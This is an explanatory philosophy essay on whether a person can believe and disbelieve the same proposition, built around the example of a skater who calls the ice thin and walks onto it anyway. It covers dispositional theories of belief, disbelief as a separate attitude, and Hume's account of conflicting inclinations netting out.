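# Belief as the net result of conflicting inclinations, and whether one can believe and disbelieve the same proposition

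## What would it mean to believe and disbelieve the same thing?

In philosophy, to believe a claim is to take it to be true, and to disbelieve it is to reject it. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether one person can do both to the same claim at the same time. Much of the disagreement comes from theories that treat a belief as a disposition, a standing tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. People often have conflicting tendencies, and some of these theories count a person as believing a claim only if the tendencies towards it outweigh the tendencies against it. On these theories, believing and disbelieving the same claim at once seems impossible, because the two sets of tendencies cannot each outweigh the other.

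A skater at the edge of a frozen lake tells a friend that the ice is thin, and then walks out on it. When the friend calls after her, she says again that the ice is thin and keeps going. She is not lying, she has not changed her mind, and she does not want to get wet. What she says suggests that she believes the ice is thin. But if the philosopher Gilbert Ryle was right in 1949 that believing this includes being prone to skate warily, her walking out on the ice suggests that she does not believe it.

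She is talking about a proposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains as whatever sentences express. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Let *p* be the proposition that the ice is thin, and not-*p* its negation, that the ice is not thin. Belief is one of many attitudes people can take to *p*, along with hope, fear and doubt.

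Most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs, which they hold even when they aren't thinking about them. The skater may have believed since Monday that the ice is thin, even while she was asleep. An occurrent judgment is a conscious act of affirming something at a particular moment, such as the thought "this ice is thin" that crosses her mind on the bank. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a gulf between the two. For example, people sincerely judge that all races are equally intelligent while being disposed to act as though they were not. If the skater judged that the ice was thin and a minute later judged that it was not, she would only have changed her mind. The puzzle requires her to have both attitudes at the same time, and standing beliefs can overlap in this way because they persist.

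Smart's *Disbelief Is a Distinct Doxastic Attitude* describes the usual three attitudes, belief, disbelief and withholding, in terms of acceptance, rejection and neutrality ("doxastic" means "having to do with belief"). Someone who believes *p* accepts it, someone who disbelieves *p* rejects it, and someone who considers *p* but does neither is withholding. A stranger who has never heard of the lake is not withholding on whether its ice is thin, because she has no attitude to the question. Smart also reserves "belief" for committed acceptance, so an inclination to believe is not enough. The skater might therefore be inclined each way without having a belief either way.

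### Four descriptions of the skater

Believing and disbelieving at once can mean several quite different things. In the table, B means "she believes", D means "she disbelieves", ¬ means "it is not the case that" and ∧ means "and".

| Description | In symbols | What it attributes to the skater |
|---|---|---|
| Believing *p* and not believing *p* | B*p* ∧ ¬B*p* | She has the belief that the ice is thin, and she lacks it |
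| Believing *p* and believing not-*p* | B*p* ∧ B¬*p* | She has one belief that the ice is thin and another that it is not |
| Believing *p* and disbelieving *p* | B*p* ∧ D*p* | She accepts that the ice is thin, and she rejects that it is |
| Believing "*p* and not-*p*" | B(*p* ∧ ¬*p*) | She has a single belief, that the ice is both thin and not thin |

Nobody can both believe *p* and not believe *p*, because that description is contradictory whatever belief turns out to be. But English makes it easy to describe someone this way by accident. Watching her go, the friend might say "she doesn't believe it's thin", and most listeners would take this to mean that she believes the ice is not thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains this kind of reading as an inference. Listeners assume that she has made up her mind about whether the ice is thin, so when they hear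 that she doesn't believe it is, they conclude that she believes it isn't. Taken literally, though, the friend's words would also be true of someone who was undecided or had never thought about the ice. So "she believes it and she doesn't" can be a literal contradiction or a loose way of saying that she has two opposed beliefs, and only the loose reading leaves open whether it could be true.

Believing *p* and believing not-*p* takes two beliefs, each of which might be sensible on its own, whereas believing "*p* and not-*p*" takes a single belief with an absurd content. Suppose the skater does have the two beliefs. She shows her belief that the ice is thin when she talks, and perhaps when she keeps her children off the lake. She shows her belief that it is not thin in how she walks. If she also believed the conjunction, she would say, do or think something because of it, and it is hard to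 find anything of that kind. She would not agree that the ice is both thin and not thin, and she makes no plans to suit such ice. To form the single belief, she would have to put the two together, and nothing guarantees that she ever will. Brouwer, in *A Paradox of Rejection*, finds it perfectly conceivable that one train of thought could lead a confused person to accept something and another lead her to reject it, without her noticing.

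How easily someone can hold inconsistent beliefs depends partly on how the mind stores beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that if the mind stores something like sentences, changing one leaves the rest as they were until some inference connects them, so inconsistent sentences can coexist. If the mind stores something more like a map, moving a mountain changes its distance from everything else on the map, and it is unclear how anyone could hold inconsistent beliefs without keeping more than one map. Neither model gives a reason to expect the skater to combine her two beliefs into one.

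It is more plausible that believing a conjunction entails believing each half of it than that believing each half entails believing the conjunction. So even if nobody could believe anything as silly as "the ice is thin and not thin", it doesn't follow that nobody has contradictory beliefs. *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?* quotes the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's wording of Aristotle's denial that anyone can have such beliefs, and that wording concerns two acts of believing in one consciousness rather than a single belief in a conjunction.

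That leaves believing *p* and disbelieving *p*. The exclusion claim is that nobody can do this at any one time, which is stronger than the claim that nobody can do it rationally. Brouwer reports that everyone in the debates on rejection seems to agree that one cannot *rationally* accept and reject the same proposition, but he finds it less plausible that doing so is impossible. The skater may well be irrational, but it doesn't follow that her state of mind is impossible.

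### Is disbelief just belief in the negation?

Many epistemologists would say that the table has one row too many because, on the usual view, disbelieving *p* is the same as believing not-*p*. Smart collects examples of philosophers who list disbelief as a separate attitude and then add, often in brackets, that it means believing that *p* is false. *Being of Two Minds* (Salmon 1995) defines disbelief this way.

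The view has a respectable motive, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. He doubted that thoughts can be sorted into positive and negative ones. For example, it is unclear which of "Christ is mortal" and "Christ does not live forever" is the affirmative thought and which is the negative one. If there is no principled way to sort them, a theory can use a single act of judging and treat every "not" as part of what the person judges. A separate act of rejection then seems unnecessary.

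Smart argues that it matters, using a character called Atheist Alfred. Alfred grows up in an isolated community that never mentions gods. He moves to a city, hears a street preacher and comes to believe that God exists. Then he learns that many people disagree, and becomes an agnostic. Later a friend persuades him that the problem of evil is serious, and he becomes an atheist. At first, Alfred has no attitude to the proposition *God exists*. Then he believes it, and then he withholds judgment on it. The question is what attitude he has to it once he is an atheist.

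On the usual view, belief and withholding are the only attitudes one can take to the proposition *God exists*. Alfred the atheist has neither, so on this view he has no attitude to it at all, just as before he met the preacher. He believes that God does not exist, but that is a different proposition. Smart concludes that Alfred must take a third attitude to *God exists*, which is disbelief. He finds some support in credences, which are degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Alfred's credence in *God exists* falls as he loses his faith, and may fall all the way to 0, but a credence of 0 is still a credence in that proposition. It would be odd if he kept a degree of confidence in it but had no outright attitude to it.

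Negated propositions raise a separate difficulty. If disbelieving a proposition is always believing its negation, then to disbelieve that the ice is *not* thin is to believe that it is not the case that the ice is not thin. People do not seem to form doubly negated beliefs, and young children can presumably reject "the ice is not thin" before they are able to form one. The natural fix is to say that rejecting not-*p* is just believing *p*. This works for ordinary purposes but not for an intuitionist, a logician who refuses to infer *p* from the falsity of not-*p*, since she may reject not-*p* and still regard *p* as an open question. Smart therefore gives his opponents the most generous version, on which rejecting a proposition consists in believing some contradictory of it, whichever one suits the case. Pruss (2025), in *Disbelief*, briefly raises the same difficulty, asking whether someone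 who believes *p* thereby disbelieves not-*p* or would need to believe the double negation, and wonders whether the whole matter is merely verbal.

The obvious reply to the Alfred argument is that believing not-*p* already is an attitude to *p*. Alfred has a view about *God exists*, namely that it is false. This reply is quite appealing, and Smart admits to being somewhat drawn to it. He interprets it in two ways.

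One is that *p* is a part of not-*p*, so anyone with an attitude to the whole has an attitude to the part. But *p* does not contain not-*p*. If Alfred regains his faith, he rejects *God does not exist* by believing *God exists*, which does not contain the proposition he rejects. The principle also leaves open which attitude he has to the part. A person who believes "if the wind drops, the ice will not hold" does not yet believe that the ice will not hold, and certainly does not believe that it will. The only candidates for Alfred's attitude are belief and withholding, and he has already given up both.

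On the other reading of the reply, accepting not-*p* is itself rejecting *p*, much as someone who asserts that the ice is not thin thereby denies that it is. Smart answers that the speaker does two things with one utterance. If belief worked like that, it would be a two-way commitment toward a pair of propositions rather than an attitude of acceptance. He also appeals to dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true and so believe certain propositions along with their negations. If believing a negation were already rejecting the proposition negated, dialetheists would accept and reject the same proposition, which according to Smart not even they think possible.

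This last step assumes that nobody can accept and reject the same proposition, which is the exclusion claim itself, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the skater does exactly that. The authority behind it is also weaker than it sounds. Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, once defended the impossibility, but Brouwer reports that Priest has since backed away from it, though not in print. The dialetheist point therefore cannot help to decide whether the exclusion claim is true. The argument about Alfred does not depend on that point, and it still holds if one grants that an attitude to *p* must have *p* itself as its object. A defender of the usual view can refuse to grant this, but is then left with a less tidy account of what beliefs are about.

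Smart goes further and argues that people often disbelieve a proposition without believing its negation. In his example, Riley has seen two Corvettes at a car show, a '65 and a '67. When a friend asks which one was red, Riley searches his memory and answers that it was the '67. He has accepted one option and rejected the other, but the thought "the red one was *not* the '65" never occurred to him, so there is no reason to suppose that he formed that belief. The case is less convincing to anyone who thinks that beliefs are dispositions. Smart allows that Riley is highly disposed to believe that the red car was not the '65, and Riley would say so at once if asked. Being ready to say it and rely on it is close to what believing it amounts to on a dispositional theory. Smart therefore needs a firm distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one, which is harder to draw on some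 theories of belief than on others.

### What the answer changes

If disbelieving *p* is believing not-*p*, then the question whether the skater can believe and disbelieve that the ice is thin is the question whether she can have contradictory beliefs. Plenty of people would say that they have had some. Smart remarks that when people discover two contradictory beliefs in themselves, the beliefs do not instantly go away. Salmon, who accepts the identification, notes that nothing in the definitions rules the combination out. Anyone who wants the exclusion claim has to add it as a separate postulate:

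∼(A believes *p* ∧ A disbelieves *p*)

Salmon thinks that the postulate is false because of Saul Kripke's example of Pierre. Pierre believes, in French, that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty, and believes, in English, that the city he calls "London" is not, without realising that they are the same city. Salmon holds that Pierre both believes and disbelieves the proposition that London is pretty, because he takes it in two ways and mistakes it for two propositions. On this account, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to assent to it under at least one way of taking it. But a rational person cannot accept a proposition, taken in one way, and also accept its negation, taken in the corresponding way.

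Unlike Pierre, the skater knows that the ice she is warning about is the ice under her feet. If Salmon is right, Pierre's case shows that the exclusion claim needs a qualification, such as "so long as she takes the proposition in the same way both times". Salmon does not settle whether the qualified claim holds. He mentions self-conscious ambivalence and the subconscious, says that one could argue either way about whether such cases are counterexamples, and sets them aside.

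If disbelief is an attitude of its own, contradictory beliefs do not show that someone believes and disbelieves the same proposition. The skater could believe both that the ice is thin and that it is not, and the exclusion claim might still be true, because she might not *reject* the proposition that the ice is thin. Smart says that people act on beliefs, which represent the world as being some way, and that no one can act on disbeliefs. On that view, her walk across the lake is evidence that she believes the ice is not thin, and only indirect evidence that she disbelieves that it is thin. Direct evidence of disbelief might be a sudden thought of "nonsense!" at the warning sign. This view seems too strict, since someone who rejects the idea that the ice is thin will also leave the rope at home, and doing so looks like part of the rejection. Still, a case can be a good example of contradictory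 beliefs but a doubtful example of believing and disbelieving the same proposition.

One can also make the exclusion claim true by definition. Pruss does not find it odd to say that someone who contradicts herself believes and disbelieves the same thing, but he suggests an alternative definition, on which to disbelieve *p* is to believe its negation *and not believe* *p*. Ordinary usage may fit this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on negation lists "disbelieve" among the words whose negative prefix yields a contrary, and contraries cannot both be true of the same thing. Under such a definition, "she believes and disbelieves that the ice is thin" implies "she believes it and does not believe it", which cannot be true of anyone. The definition does not rule out her believing that the ice is thin and also believing that it is not.

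## What does it mean to call belief a disposition?

Salt is soluble even while it sits in the salt cellar. Calling it soluble means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Solubility is the disposition, dissolving is its manifestation, and going into the water is the trigger. Dispositional theories treat belief in much the same way. If the skater has believed since Monday that the ice is thin, then since Monday she has been disposed to do, say or feel certain things if the occasion arose, even if nothing in particular has been going on in her mind.

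### Acting as if the ice were thin

On the simplest theory of this kind, believing *p* is being disposed to act as if *p* were true. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, traces the idea to Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". In the 1930s R. B. Braithwaite turned it into a two-part definition: someone who believes *p* entertains *p* and is disposed to act as if *p* were true. Braithwaite took entertaining *p* to be no more than understanding a sentence that expresses it. A person who laughs at the skater's warning understands it as well as she does, so the difference between believing and not believing it must lie in the disposition to act.

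How does someone act as if the ice were thin? Staying off it is the natural answer, but it holds only for people who want to stay dry and who think that thin ice breaks. A rescue diver who wants to practise falling through will head for the spot she believes is thinnest. A small child may believe that the ice is thin, have no idea that thin ice is dangerous, and run straight out. The theory predicts nothing about any of these people until it takes account of what else they believe and what they want:

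If she wants to stay dry, and believes that thin ice breaks under a skater, then she will stay off the ice.

So the skater's walk across the lake is evidence against her believing that the ice is thin only because she does not want to get wet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. It was a problem for philosophers who hoped to explain belief entirely in terms of outward behaviour, because the condition mentions a desire and another belief. They might try to replace the desire with more behaviour, but Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, uses an example about umbrellas to show why this fails. In the lake example, wanting to get wet would become, among other things, being disposed to walk out on thin ice. Believing that the ice is thin would then become being disposed to stay off it unless one is disposed to walk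 out on it, which is true of everybody, whatever they believe.

Hacker has a different objection, to the phrase "as if". Foxes eat meat, and so in a sense act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to credit them with that belief. He thinks the phrase can be made precise only by reading it as "acting as if one *believed* that *p*", which can't explain what believing is because it already uses the concept of belief.

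### Ryle's list

Ryle's account depends less on that phrase, because he lists what the believer is prone to do. Philosophers call a disposition single-track if it shows itself in only one way, as solubility does, and multi-track if it shows itself in several. Hardness is multi-track because a hard object resists denting, scratches softer things and makes a sound when struck. For Ryle, belief is multi-track too. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells herself and others so without hesitating, agrees with people who say it, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from the claim. She is also prone to shudder, to skate warily, to picture the accidents that might happen, and to warn other skaters. W. V. Quine later called a belief, in the clearest cases, a bundle of dispositions, and his examples range from accepting a bet to tidying the front room.

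Ryle distinguishes the "theoretical moves" in his list, such as drawing conclusions, from the practical and imaginative ones. The skater makes the theoretical moves and even warns her friend, but she does not skate warily. Ryle wrote as though all these things go together, which they usually do, but in that passage he gave no rule for cases in which a person does some of them and not others.

Other people can see her shudder, but some items on the list, such as her picturing an accident, are private. Philosophers often classify Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is really talk about outward behaviour. Owens argues that this is a mistake, pointing out that Ryle described much of ordinary thinking as internal monologue. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, is more cautious and claims Ryle as a wavering forerunner of his own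 view. If private thoughts and feelings belong on the list, some of the best-known objections to behaviourism do not apply to the dispositional account.

In 1992 L. Jonathan Cohen went further and left outward behaviour out altogether. On his account, to believe *p* is to be disposed, when considering whether *p*, normally to feel that *p* is true and not-*p* false, whether or not one is willing to speak or act accordingly. If the skater feels the truth of what she tells her friend, she believes that the ice is thin, wherever she walks. Hacker replies that to feel that something is true is to have a hunch, and that a hunch is already an inclination to believe, so Cohen explains belief in terms of something that presupposes it. Cohen's account also makes the skater an easy case only by ignoring how she acts, which is half of the evidence that made her puzzling.

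### How much of the list does a believer need?

Schwitzgebel keeps the long list of dispositions and uses stereotypes to explain what it takes to match it. A stereotypical tiger is striped and has four legs, but a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. Character traits work similarly. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes responding angrily to small provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight, and being hot-tempered is just fitting that stereotype well enough. For Schwitzgebel, each belief also has a stereotype, made up of the dispositions people are apt to associate with it. To believe *p* is to match the stereotype for believing *p* "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects".

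The dispositions fall into three main groups. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a behavioural disposition to go to the fridge if she wants a beer. She is also disposed to feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none, which is a phenomenal disposition because it involves having a certain conscious experience. Finally, she is disposed to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, and Schwitzgebel calls dispositions of this kind cognitive.

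A person who has every disposition in the stereotype always counts as a believer, and a person who has none of them never does. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions someone has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes *p*. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of assent to the words "the ice is thin" is not sufficient, since someone might not understand the words or might be deceiving herself.

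What counts as an appropriate match also depends on why one is asking. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone wondering how she will do in a quiz on dates may say she believes they landed there in 1620. In another conversation, saying so would be misleading. Her state of mind is the same in both, and only the best way to describe it changes. Schwitzgebel therefore leaves room for people who are in between believing and not believing.

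Owens accepts most of this but rejects the idea that each belief has its own stereotype. If the stereotype includes every disposition people would associate with the belief in *any* circumstances, it includes almost anything, even the rescue diver's disposition to head for the thinnest ice. If it includes only what people would expect of someone with ordinary desires, the diver matches it badly, although she has no doubt that the ice is thin. Owens proposes to match all of a person's beliefs, desires and character traits together against all of her dispositions. Schwitzgebel can answer that the diver's unusual desire excuses her failure to stay off the ice, so this failure doesn't count against her believing that it is thin. That seems right, but he would be conceding part of Owens's point, because nobody could tell which failures to excuse without knowing a good deal about the rest of her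 mind.

### The matching list for disbelief

The same method gives a list of dispositions for disbelieving that the ice is thin. Each entry in the table applies to an ordinary skater who wants to stay dry, knows that thin ice can break, and has no reason to hide her opinion.

| Occasion | If she believes that the ice is thin | If she disbelieves that the ice is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks her about the ice | She says that it is thin | She denies that it is thin |
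| Someone else gives an opinion | She objects if they call the ice safe | She objects if they call it thin |
| She wants to cross the lake | She walks round, or goes out warily with a rope | She goes straight across and leaves the rope at home |
| She sees a warning sign | She feels that it is right | She feels that it is nonsense |
| The ice creaks | She feels alarmed | She hardly notices, or puts it down to the cold |
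| A drill shows a foot of solid ice | She is surprised | She feels that she was right |
| She thinks about what follows | She concludes that it won't hold a car | She concludes that the sign must be out of date |

Disbelief requires more than failing to match the left-hand list. The stranger who has never heard of the lake has no tendency either to say that its ice is thin or to deny it. Someone who is withholding judgment has a different pattern, which might include answering "I don't know", testing the ice with a stick, and feeling little surprise whatever the drill shows.

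A single row can fail to distinguish disbelief from never having considered the question. If the stranger never thought about the ice, she might walk straight across the lake without a rope, just as she would if she disbelieved that the ice was thin. The difference would show in how she reacted when someone asked about the ice or when it creaked. So a dispositional theory of disbelief needs the entries about speech, feeling and reasoning at least as much as the one about crossing the lake.

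The right-hand column also lists, almost unchanged, the dispositions of someone who believes that the ice is *not* thin. This does not prove that disbelieving *p* and believing not-*p* are the same attitude, but a dispositionalist who wants to separate them must find a disposition to act, think or feel that comes with one and not the other. The feeling of "nonsense!" is a candidate, since it is a reaction to the claim itself, but it is hard to think of many others.

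The skater on the lake fits the left-hand column when she speaks but the right-hand column when she walks. We can't conclude anything from this until we know whether a person can have a disposition that she fails to show.

### A packed glass is still fragile

Someone wraps a wine glass in thick padding and drops it. The glass doesn't break, but it was still fragile, which is why it needed the padding. The salt in the cellar is soluble but hasn't dissolved because nobody has put it in water, whereas the glass did get its trigger, the drop, and the padding kept it from breaking.

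A belief can go unexpressed in both ways. Usually nobody is asking the skater about the ice. Sometimes someone asks and she doesn't answer, because she has lost her voice or promised to keep quiet. Schwitzgebel says that she is excused in such cases, meaning that her silence doesn't count against her having the belief. His own example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge but won't say so because speaking would set off a bomb.

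There are two ways to describe what has happened to the glass, and Schwitzgebel leaves the choice between them open. One can say that the disposition had hidden conditions all along, so that a fragile glass is one that would break if someone dropped it *and it had no padding, and nobody caught it, and so on*. Or one can keep the condition short and accept that an object sometimes fails to do what it is disposed to do. Behind this choice lie two senses of "disposed to":

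- **What someone would do.** A person is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if she would do it in those circumstances.
- **A tendency that something else may counteract.** A person is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if something about her tends to make her do it then, even if something else stops her.

In the first sense, the glass in its padding is not disposed to break when dropped, because it would not break, but in the second sense it is. Suppose the skater is afraid of the ice but too proud to turn back while her friends are watching. In the first sense, she is not disposed to stay off the ice while they watch, but in the second sense she may well be, even though her pride is stronger than her fear.

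The two senses differ on whether a person can have conflicting dispositions. In the first sense, nobody can be disposed both to step onto the ice and to stay off it in exactly the same circumstances, because she would do only one of them. In the second sense she can, just as the wind can push a boat one way while the current pushes it the other. So a philosopher who writes that believers are "disposed to" act in some way, without specifying the sense, leaves open whether a believer can have opposing dispositions at the same time.

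The second sense is also easier to abuse. If a tendency never has to prevail, a theorist could credit anyone with any tendency and explain away the missing behavior. So there should be some independent sign of the tendency. One sign is that it takes effect when the opposing influence goes away, as when the glass breaks once it is out of the box, or the proud skater comes straight back to the bank once her friends have left. Another is a partial effect, such as a racing pulse or a shorter stride.

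Schwitzgebel considers a similar test for excuses. When Joe keeps quiet because of the bomb, we can expect him to fit the stereotype in every other way, including in what he says silently to himself. If he denied having any beer without such a reason, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that a strict rule can capture this difference, because deciding whether a failure is isolated enough to excuse is much the same as deciding whether the general description still fits. The skater in the original story has no such excuse, since nobody has dared her to cross and she isn't showing off. Her walking out therefore counts as a real departure from the stereotype for believing that the ice is thin.

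Hacker doubts that the comparison with glass helps. A vase can be fragile and never break, but a person who is never cheerful does not have a cheerful disposition. In ordinary English, a person's dispositions are lasting traits that she shows regularly. We can say that someone is *disposed* to go to the cinema tonight, but not that she *has a disposition* to do so. Since people can believe something for a few moments and then forget it, Hacker concludes that beliefs are not dispositions. This is persuasive as a point about the English word, but dispositionalists can use the word more broadly, for anything about a person that makes such conditionals true of her. Hacker himself allows that a person may be *liable* to do something that she never does because the occasion never comes, and liability is closer to what dispositionalists need.

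### Three objections

Schwitzgebel points out that mentioning desires and other beliefs makes a dispositional account circular only if the account is meant to replace all talk of beliefs with talk of something else. He wants to say when it is right to describe a person as believing *p*, and he is happy to assume that she has other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such an account no longer does much to help those who want to show that the mind is wholly physical. It also mentions a possible solution for them, associated with Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. One writes down all of a theory's claims about how beliefs and desires interact with each other, with the senses and with behaviour, and then defines them all at once as whatever states fit that description.

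A second objection is that people can act as if they believed something they don't, and can believe something without showing it in their behaviour. An actor can behave as if the ice were thin when he knows it is a stage floor, and Hacker mentions people in Stalinist Russia who resolved always to act and speak as if Stalin were benevolent. For beliefs that don't show in behaviour, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the examples of a recently paralysed person and of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong but keeps quiet. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a species of "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them.

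Part of the reply is that most of these people would behave differently in other circumstances. The actor walks normally after the play, and the Muscovite would speak up if it were safe. This doesn't cover the weather watchers, who could not act on their beliefs in any circumstances. For them, Schwitzgebel relies on the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. The weather watchers would still be surprised by snow in July and draw conclusions from a dark cloud. If they would not, there would be no reason to think they had beliefs about the weather. The reply works, but it makes belief harder to check from outside, because a pretender who never dropped the act would differ from a believer only in what he privately thought and felt.

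The last objection is that believers do have these dispositions, but having them *is* not believing. Hacker argues that if someone is disposed to meet a friend's train, that is because she believes that the friend is on it, so the belief cannot consist in the disposition. He also contrasts "I believe that the ice is thin, but it isn't", which sounds like a contradiction, with "I tend to behave as if the ice were thin, but it isn't", which sounds like someone admitting to a bad habit.

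A dispositionalist like Ryle or Schwitzgebel can answer each point. People also say that a man snaps at waiters because he is hot-tempered. This explains one thing he is disposed to do by fitting it into a wider pattern, and his temper need not be anything more than that pattern. As for the two sentences, someone who sincerely says that the ice *isn't* thin thereby lacks one of the central dispositions for believing that it is. Her sentence makes sense because she is reporting only part of the pattern.

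The objection has a scientific version that these answers do not address. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored or used in the right way. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel says this is probably the dominant view among philosophers, although he rejects it. For a representationalist, the dispositions are effects of what the mind has stored. In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate this with a person who has stored the belief that there are eight planets but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127. They predict that she will take longer to agree to the second claim, because she has to infer it. A dispositionalist can count the delay among her dispositions, but the representationalist has an explanation of why it occurs.

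Schwitzgebel answers that nobody knows enough about how the mind works to base a definition of belief on it. He wrote in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that he would give up dispositionalism if science found the one structure that a person has when she believes, say, that her daughter is at school. Owens thinks relying on such a structure is risky, and borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Suppose the mind has two separate stores of information, one that controls what people say and another that controls the rest of what they do. Then no single inner state would do everything people expect of a belief, and anyone who had identified beliefs with such states would have to conclude that there are no beliefs. On a dispositional theory, people would still have beliefs, because most people's words and actions would still be consistent with each other most of the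 time.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a person can have contradictory beliefs by keeping them in separate mental stores. For an ordinary, cautious skater, it makes little practical difference whether "belief" refers to the pattern of dispositions or to whatever produces it. The two views disagree about a skater who says that the ice is thin but walks out on it. A representationalist who knew everything she was disposed to say, do and feel could still wonder what her mind had stored about the ice, while Schwitzgebel would say that there was nothing more to find out about what she believes.

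## How could conflicting inclinations add up to one belief?

Ryle listed what a believer is prone to do, and Schwitzgebel asks how well a person matches such a list. Neither gives a formula for someone whose tendencies conflict. The simplest formula is to treat belief as what remains after the opposing tendencies cancel out. On this view, the skater believes that the ice is thin if her inclinations to accept that claim outweigh her inclinations to reject it.

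An inclination to believe a proposition is a disposition in the weaker sense, a tendency to accept the proposition that something else, such as an opposing inclination, can outweigh. One person can therefore be inclined both to believe and to disbelieve the same proposition. The on-balance view allows any amount of conflict among inclinations and denies only that this conflict produces conflicting beliefs.

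### Hume's subtraction

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) uses subtraction to explain hesitant belief in two neighbouring sections. In *Of the probability of chances*, Hume imagines a man about to throw a die with one figure on four sides and a different figure on the other two. The man has learned from experience that a thrown die comes to rest with one side up, so his mind moves by habit from the throw to the result. Nothing favours any one side, so the push from habit divides equally into six. The four parts for the first figure then reunite, as do the two for the second. But both figures cannot turn up at once, so the two combined pushes oppose each other, and "the inferior destroys the superior, as far as its strength goes". Subtracting two sixths from four sixths leaves a push of two sixths towards the first figure.

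For Hume, to believe something is to have an especially vivid idea of it, and the vividness depends on the strength of the inclination. The strength left after subtracting the opposing inclination is therefore the man's degree of belief that the first figure will come up. Hume writes that the man "in a manner believes" it, with some hesitation.

Hume, in *Of the probability of causes*, applies the same idea to mixed experience. Suppose a man has watched a port for years and found that nineteen ships in twenty return. If twenty ships are leaving today, he can picture nineteen coming home and one sinking without any conflict. If he is wondering about a single ship, all twenty past cases bear on the same event, and they conflict because the ship cannot both return and sink. Hume thinks that the nineteen agreeing views combine into one stronger view. He rejects the alternative, that each past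 case produces a separate expectation, because people who reason from past cases reach one conclusion, not many similar ones. The opposing view then cancels part of the combined one, and the mind moves to the stronger side only with the force that is left.

Hume's argument rests on the experience of reaching a conclusion, which gives some reason to think that one belief results but doesn't show that the weaker inclination disappears. Hume says that a past case keeps its power to present a view of the event even when other cases oppose it, and he writes of a "contrary belief" that accompanies the less likely outcome. If he meant this strictly, the man at the port would believe both that the ship will return and, much more weakly, that it will sink. The rest of the section fits better with reading the "contrary belief" as an ingredient of the final belief, an inclination that would have been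 a belief itself if nothing had opposed it.

The later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, in the Renascence Editions text, contains a shorter version in which the greater number of views simply gives one event "the advantage over its antagonist". Hume returns to subtraction in the chapter on miracles, where he tells the reader to deduct the smaller number of experiences from the greater. He says a hundred experiences against fifty leave only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong expectation.

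### Lines that look unequal

The die is an easy case, partly because people rarely have strong feelings about dice. Perceptual illusions are harder because the outweighed inclination remains noticeable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines knows they are equal, but one still looks longer.

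This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Armstrong did in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), that perceiving is a way of acquiring beliefs. The person who has measured the lines sees them as unequal but does not acquire the belief that they are. Armstrong answered that the beliefs we get from our senses are sometimes "held in check by stronger beliefs that we already possess" (quoted in Goldstick, *In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception*, 2021). George Pitcher, who defended a similar theory in 1971, said that the perceiver suppresses an inclination to believe.

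Goldstick thinks Armstrong put the point badly, because a belief that someone never comes to hold is not one of her beliefs, not even one held in check. He prefers to say that she has an inclination to believe. Roughly, a person acquires an inclination to believe *p* when she starts to believe *p*, or would have started to if she had not had certain other beliefs. The person looking at the lines would have believed that they were unequal if she had never measured them, so she has the inclination without the belief.

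Goldstick also compares conflicts between inclinations to believe with a traditional picture of the will, on which desires compete and the person wills whichever one wins and moves her to act. Likewise, only the winning inclination is the person's belief. The losing inclination may persist. The line still looks longer, just as a dieter may still want the cake.

So Goldstick, like Hume, gets one belief out of conflicting inclinations, but subtraction always reduces the stronger inclination, whereas an inclination can win a contest without being weakened. The illusion seems to fit a contest better. Sight is normally enough to convince someone that one line is longer than another, and she relied on sight when she read the ruler. If the look of the lines counted against their being equal with its usual weight, she should be much less sure that they are equal while she is looking at them than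 when she shuts her eyes. People who know the illusion do not seem to waver like this. They know that the arrowheads are misleading, so they give the appearance no weight, however vivid it is.

A defender of subtraction can accept this and say that only the weight the person still gives to the appearance goes into the sum. That seems fair, but it makes the inclinations less basic than they looked, because how much each one counts then depends on her other beliefs, including those about where the inclination came from.

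Armstrong faced a similar objection. Someone who has seen the drawing a hundred times may feel no temptation to believe that the lines are unequal. He replied that she *would* have come to believe it if she had lacked her other beliefs. This saves his theory of perception, which needs only a truth about what would have happened. It helps the on-balance view less, because a fact about what she would have believed in other circumstances is not obviously a force acting on her now, and it is hard to see what there is to subtract.

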